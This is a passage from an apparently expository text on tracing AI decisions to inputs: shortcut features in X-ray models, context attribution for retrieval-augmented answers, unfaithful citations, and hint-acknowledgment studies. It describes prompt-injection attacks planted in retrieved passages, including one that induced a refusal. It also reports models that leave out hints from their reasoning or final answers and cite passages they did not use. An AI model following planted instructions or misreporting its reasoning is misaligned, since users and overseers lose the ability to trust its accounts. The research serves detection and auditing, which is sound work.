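Some checks can show, without a heat map, that a model relies on the wrong part of an input. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The records listed pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images. A network that could recognize which hospital an image came from would therefore have a large advantage in predicting pneumonia.

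The hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 because it is often enough to rank an image with pneumonia above one without. In about 73 percent of such pairs, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. In nearly all other pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half of the time.

A network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Within a single hospital, where recognizing the hospital can't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on one hospital did about as well on their own images, with 0.802 and 0.750. On X-rays from a third source, a hospital network in Indiana, the joint network's AUC was 0.815. (That figure is imprecise, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.)

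Zech and colleagues also trained a network to recognize the hospital from the image. It correctly identified the hospital for 22,050 of 22,062 images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. This proves that the images contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

To check this, the researchers deliberately made the hospital a clue to whether a patient had pneumonia. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent. In one group, the rate was the same at both hospitals. In others, it was 9 percent at one hospital and 1 percent at the other. Networks trained on the unequal groups did better on new patients from the same two hospitals, but the improvement didn't carry over to patients in Indiana. The groups were designed to differ only in how pneumonia was divided between the hospitals,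 so the networks had probably gained their advantage by recognizing the hospital.

A comparison with radiologists' markings could have shown that something was wrong but might not have identified the hospital as the cause. When the researchers mapped the evidence that an image came from NIH, they found that many regions of each image contributed. The small labels that mark a patient's left or right side were among the most influential features.

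The company can test for reliance on the finance footer in a similar way, by measuring how well the model does on finance emails alone. All of them carry the footer, so it can't help the model separate the responsive ones from the rest. If the model does much worse on these emails than on the whole collection, it probably relies on the footer or on something else that identifies the finance department. To learn whether the footer affected the decision on the lawyer's document, the investigator would still have to delete it from that document and run the model again.

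## How well can we tell which passages a language model's answer rests on?

Suppose the lawyer asks a language model when the company made the disputed payment. Software searches the company's files and puts the ten passages that best match his question into the model's prompt, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model answers "March 12", and the lawyer wants to know which of the ten passages the date came from.

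The ten passages are much like a bag of instances, with the answer in place of the bag's label, except that the answer is text instead of a yes or no. Investigators therefore keep the model's original answer, change the passages, and measure the probability the model now assigns to that answer. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the text before it, so a single run is enough to compute it.

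Passages can also depend on each other in ways the OR rule doesn't allow. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one passage stating that Alice is taller than Bob and another stating that Bob is taller than Charlie. A model needs both to conclude that Alice is taller than Charlie. The order of sentences in a prompt also matters, so deleting one can change the meaning of the next. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a text that mentions John, then Charlie, and then "he". If an investigator deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" now refers to John.

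The largest difference is that a language model may be able to answer without the passages. Under the OR rule, an empty bag is negative. But if the lawyer asks when the US Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a model will probably answer "1977" even if no passage gives the date, because it learned the date in training.

### Random deletions and a linear fit

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues call the task of finding the responsible passages *context attribution*. Their method, ContextCite, works as follows:

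1. Divide the retrieved text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Make 32 shortened versions of the text, flipping a coin for every sentence in each version to decide whether to keep it.
3. Run the model on each version and record p, the probability it assigns to the original answer.
4. Convert each p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a linear formula can give any number while a probability must lie between 0 and 1.
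5. Find the weights w_i for which b + Σ w_i v_i best predicts the log-odds, where v_i is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was deleted.

The weight w_i is the score of sentence i. For example, if the answer's probability is usually 0.9 with a sentence and 0.1 without it, the log-odds differ by about 4.4, so the sentence should get roughly that score.

In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 runs and 98 unknown weights, ordinary regression has infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. ContextCite uses LASSO, a kind of regression that penalizes large weights and sets most weights to exactly zero. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed then grows roughly as k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. In the Antarctica example,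 two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and deleting both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately.

Attribution with 32 runs takes about 32 times as much computation as generating the answer, but the runs can be done in parallel and reused to attribute any other sentence in the answer. Deleting each input sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs. In tests on two small models, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as this leave-one-out method, attention weights and gradients.

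Researchers measure the scores' accuracy by deleting new random sets of sentences and checking whether the scores rank the effects in the right order. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is perfect. The table shows ContextCite's results on newer models, as measured in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026).

| Model | Questions on one article | Questions on several documents | News summaries |
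|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The scores are lowest for questions that require combining several documents, where we would expect a sum of separate effects to fit worst. On every task, they are also lower for the largest of the three models than for the other two. The test favors ContextCite because the method fits its weights to random deletions and is then tested on more of them.

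A different test deletes only the top-ranked sentence and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls. No method can beat exact leave-one-out on this test, because it picks the sentence whose deletion causes the largest drop. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out with less compute, for example by using a smaller model in place of the original. On the multi-document questions, deleting AttriBoT's top sentence caused twice as large a drop as deleting ContextCite's for Qwen 3 8B, but little more than half as large a drop for Llama 3 8B. AttriBoT's shortcuts therefore seem to have made it much less accurate on Llama.

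ContextCite can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a retrieved text. It ranked the hidden instruction first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. It did somewhat worse on two small sets of attacks on Phi-3-mini, ranking the instruction first in 90 percent of 20 handwritten attacks and 85 percent of 22 computer-generated ones. One of the apparent failures was probably correct, because the model gave the response the attacker wanted even without the attack. The attack was meant to make the model refuse to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence in the article about a war protester who set himself on fire.

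ContextCite has more trouble when one part of an answer follows from another. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age depends on the passage that gives his birth year, but ContextCite holds the earlier part of the answer fixed while it deletes passages. The model can still work out the age from the birth year it already wrote, so ContextCite may not attribute the age to the passage.

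### Attribution for less than the cost of one run

ContextCite has to start again for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids this with a method called AT2, which predicts the effects of deletions from the model's attention weights. Each layer of a transformer has several sets of attention weights, called *heads*, and some are much more informative than others. When a model answered a question about field goals in a football game, one head focused on the distances in the answer (21, 25 and 27 yards), while two others focused on seemingly unrelated words.

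AT2 gives each head h a coefficient θ_h and scores passage i as

Σ_h θ_h a_hi,

where a_hi is the attention that head h gives to the passage while the model writes the answer. To learn the coefficients, the researchers made 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 examples and chose the coefficients that best predicted the results. That takes about 64,000 runs, but afterwards each attribution takes less than half the time of a single run. Compared with ContextCite at 32 runs per answer, AT2 pays for itself after about 2,000 answers.

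The scores were about as accurate as those from a separate regression for each answer, even on a model for which simply averaging over all heads did poorly. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. But the tests covered only three models with at most 8 billion parameters, and AT2 needs the attention weights, which companies selling access to their models don't normally reveal.

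AT2 can also trace an answer to the reasoning that a model writes before answering. An investigator could therefore avoid the problem with the man's age by first tracing "34" to the sentence about his birth year and then tracing that sentence to a passage.

Liaw and colleagues point out that methods like these have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern language models. But an investigator can check an individual attribution by making a few extra random deletions and seeing whether the scores predict their effects.

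### When several passages say the same thing

Suppose five of the retrieved passages give March 12 as the payment date, and any one of them is enough for the answer. Deleting one has no effect. In ContextCite's random deletions, a particular passage makes a difference only when the other four are all missing, which has a probability of 1/16, so its weight is 1/16 of the full effect. With only 32 runs, there is a 36 percent chance that no run deletes all five, in which case the regression's data would not show that they matter.

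Wang and colleagues tested such a case on long texts. They took an instruction to give a certain wrong answer and inserted it at five random places in each text. They then divided the text into 100-word passages and used several methods to find the passages with the instruction. The second column of the table shows the share of the full effect each copy would get in the simple example with five identical passages. The last two columns show the precision (the share of selected passages that contained the instruction) and the time that the researchers measured on texts of about 11,000 words, using Llama 3.1 8B.

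| Method | Credit per copy | Precision | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.17 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 1/16 | 0.72 | 411 |
| Shapley values | 1/5 | 0.68 | 456 |
| Each passage alone | 1 | 0.94 | 4 |
| TracLLM | – | 0.94 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected. ContextCite did much better, partly because all five copies are missing in about 16 of its 500 runs. Running the model on each passage alone was as accurate as any other method and by far the fastest. It takes as many runs as leave-one-out, but each run covers 100 words instead of about 11,000.

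TracLLM, the researchers' own method, searches by repeated halving, much like group testing. To find K passages, it divides the text into at most 2K groups and estimates each group's Shapley value. It keeps the K highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. Two changes make it more sensitive to passages that matter only in certain combinations. It averages only the largest 20 percent or so of a group's contributions, and it runs the search with several scoring methods and gives each passage its highest score.

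In this experiment, TracLLM took about 100 times as long as testing each passage alone and was no more accurate. In three other tests, with false passages planted among 50 retrieved ones, its precision was 0.78 to 0.89, which was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the simpler method's. But these attacks suited the simpler method, because each planted text could generally cause the wrong answer without the others. Testing each passage alone would fail on the question about Alice and Charlie. It would also miss an attack that puts Bob's favorite phrase in one passage and an instruction to output that phrase in another.

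Wang and colleagues prove that, if K is large enough, TracLLM with exact Shapley values finds every responsible passage when any one of them alone is enough for the answer or when the answer needs all of them. The proof doesn't cover mixtures, such as an answer that needs passage 2 and either passage 8 or passage 9.

If a company doesn't reveal the probabilities its model assigns to words, TracLLM can instead compare the text of each new answer with the original answer. Most published tests of these methods use models with 1 to 70 billion parameters that anyone can download, so it is less clear how well the methods work on the strongest commercial models.

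### When the model learned the answer in training

Knowledge from training acts like another copy of a passage, except that the investigator can't delete it. If the model would answer "1977" from training alone, deleting the passage with that date changes little, so the passage gets a low score even though it supports the answer.

Testing each passage alone works best when passages repeat each other, but here it fails in a different way. The model answers "1977" whichever passage it sees, so even a greeting appears to be enough to produce that answer. Wang and colleagues' experiments largely avoided this problem because the attackers' answers were false, so a model was unlikely to have learned them in training.

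To control what three models had learned, Trinh and colleagues trained each one further on a set of cybersecurity documents, then asked it multiple-choice questions. Every prompt had six passages, three from those documents and three based on documents not used in this training. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after the extra training. Agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which rely on the probability of the answer, also tended to give lower scores after the training.

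Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they think a passage that supports an answer should keep its score when the model learns the same fact elsewhere. That requirement is reasonable for finding supporting evidence. But a score meant to show the effect of removing the passage should fall, since the model now depends less on the passage.

The researchers also tested whether the scores could tell the two kinds of passage apart. All four methods were right about half the time, the same as guessing. However, the correct answer in this test depended on which documents a passage came from, not on whether the model used it. A model can take a date from its prompt even if it saw the same date in training, and it can ignore a passage that is new to it. A method that perfectly identified what the model relied on could therefore fail this test too.

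Their results before the extra training also show how much the passages overlapped. For Qwen 3 32B, keeping only the three passages TracLLM ranked highest preserved all of the accuracy gain from having the passages. Deleting those three removed only 44 percent of the gain, so the other three must have supplied much of the same help.

An investigator can get some idea of how much an answer depends on training by running the model once with no passages. If the probability of "March 12" falls from 0.9 to almost zero, the answer depends on the passages. If the probability of "1977" stays at 0.9, the model didn't need the passages, although it may still have taken the date from one of them.

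Another option is to examine the model's internal activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from training. The best had an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. When a model drew on the wrong source, the risk of an error rose by 30 to 70 percent. These classifiers would show the lawyer that an answer came from training, but they don't identify which passage an answer relied on.

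### Citations that support an answer and citations the model used

Many systems have the model cite passages as it writes. Readers can then check whether a cited passage supports the answer, but that doesn't show whether the model used it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls it "a critical, unverified assumption" that a cited document influenced the statement it accompanies.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the cited document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause the statement. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes this, and then looks for a document that agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful. The paper calls this *post-rationalization*.

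A passage can also lead a model to an answer without supporting it. For example, a model might misread a passage about a planned payment and give the planned date as the date of the actual payment. Context attribution would identify that passage, while a search for supporting evidence would not. Using both methods is helpful because an answer is more likely to be wrong if the passages that led to it don't support it. In the ContextCite experiments, Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the highest-scoring passages than when it saw the whole text.

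To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, answer questions with citations. They then added a short phrase from each answer, usually two to four tokens, to another document and asked again. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered document for that statement 12 percent of the time if the document was a random one, and 57 percent of the time if the model had earlier judged the document relevant but not cited it.

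Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control for how often the model would have cited the same document with nothing added. The control rate is zero for a passage that the model hadn't cited for the claim, because removing the added words restores the original prompt, and a model that doesn't choose words at random then gives its original answer.

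The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for some other sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the rate is 100 percent with nothing added, so the rate of 79 to 90 percent with the added words is not evidence that they attract citations. If only citations for the claim in question count, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three models that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers to questions that require searching. Khan and Bhuyan took four words from each model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. The table shows how often each model then switched its citation to that passage.

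| Source of questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers evidently did little to improve the citations, although the experiment could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points. On the same kind of questions, the rate was 57 percent for Command R+ and only 14 percent here. The missing control can't explain this gap, because the control rate for uncited passages is zero. The two tests differed in other ways, including the model, the choice of phrase and the exclusion of answers that didn't repeat the statement.

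Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but their test could make the rates in the table too high or too low. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model cited that passage instead. The added words are relevant to the question, so the model may have used them the second time, in which case the new citation was faithful. The test could also miss unfaithful citations, because a model that never switches to the passage with added words could still answer from training and cite a suitable passage afterwards.

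Changing the fact itself is a more direct test. Wallat and colleagues point out that if someone alters the relevant information in a document the model used, the model should either change its answer or get the same answer from somewhere else. If the model cites passage 4 for the payment date, an investigator can change "March 12" to "March 19" in that passage. If the answer changes to March 19, the model relied on passage 4. If the answer stays the same, the date may come from another passage, so the investigator can make the same change in all of them. If the model still answers "March 12", it must have gotten the date from outside the passages.

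### How accurate are models' own reports?

The lawyer could also ask the model which passages it used. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the model's own citations had a precision of 0.61 to 0.74 when the attacker had planted false passages, but only 0.21 to 0.25 when the attacker had planted instructions. This difference makes sense because the prompt asked the model for texts that support its answer, and an instruction to give a certain answer doesn't look like support the way a false passage does.

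Other researchers study the reasoning that models write before they answer. They ask a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, then select the cases where the hint changed the answer. The hint must have influenced the model in those cases, so an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 downloadable reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hints. The table shows the lowest and highest rates he found, and two he quotes from an earlier hint study by Chen and colleagues.

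| Model | Tested by | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chen and colleagues | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Chen and colleagues | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

The models' training and developer predicted how often they acknowledged hints better than their size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. The models acknowledged a user's suggested answer only 53.9 percent of the time, the second-lowest rate of the six kinds. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, which found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A lawyer who had seen such a model acknowledge a harmful hint might wrongly assume that it would also acknowledge a helpful one.

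Small differences between these rates mean little, because it is often unclear whether a piece of reasoning acknowledges a hint. Young compared three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The lawyer will usually not learn about the hint from the final answer alone. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it. Final answers are also usually much shorter, which is a simpler explanation for part of the gap.

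These studies cover only hints that changed the answer. They don't measure how often a model names something that had no effect. They also leave out cases where the hint agreed with what the model would have answered anyway, such as when a passage confirms what the model learned in training.

### Tokens as instances

Some researchers use multiple-instance learning to detect *hallucinations*, which are statements that a language model makes up. They treat the answer itself as the bag and its tokens as the instances. People or software label whole answers as hallucinated or correct, and the detector has to learn which tokens are responsible.

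*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) introduced a detector of this kind called HaMI. It uses the language model's internal activations to score every token in an answer, then uses only the few highest-scoring tokens to detect hallucination. It is trained to separate the top tokens of hallucinated answers from those of correct ones, and to give neighboring tokens similar scores, because false statements usually extend over several words.

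*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) proposes a simpler detector that computes many features for each token, takes the highest value of each feature across the answer, and adds these values using learned weights. On four sets of questions and three language models, it detected hallucinated answers about as well as the strongest version of HaMI. It typically added 0.5 percent to the response time. That version of HaMI took 7 to 34 times as long because it generates several answers to each question and compares their meanings.

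The output of Fujikawa and Sato's detector can be split exactly among the tokens, because each feature's highest value comes from a particular token. But different features can reach their highest values at different tokens, so there may be no single decisive token. A token's features also reflect earlier text, so if an answer gives a false date in its first sentence, the detector may react to the final period instead.

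The detection results are AUC values for whole answers, so they don't test which tokens the detectors pick. A detector can recognize a hallucinated answer without locating the false statement, much as Jia and colleagues' highest-score model recognized faulty reasoning chains without locating the error.

Fujikawa and Sato also used long answers in which individual names and other entities are labeled true or false based on web searches. They found that combining evidence from all tokens, rather than looking at one fixed position, improved detection more on these answers than on short ones. Labels like these also let researchers test the tokens directly, by counting how often a detector's highest-scoring token falls within a false entity.
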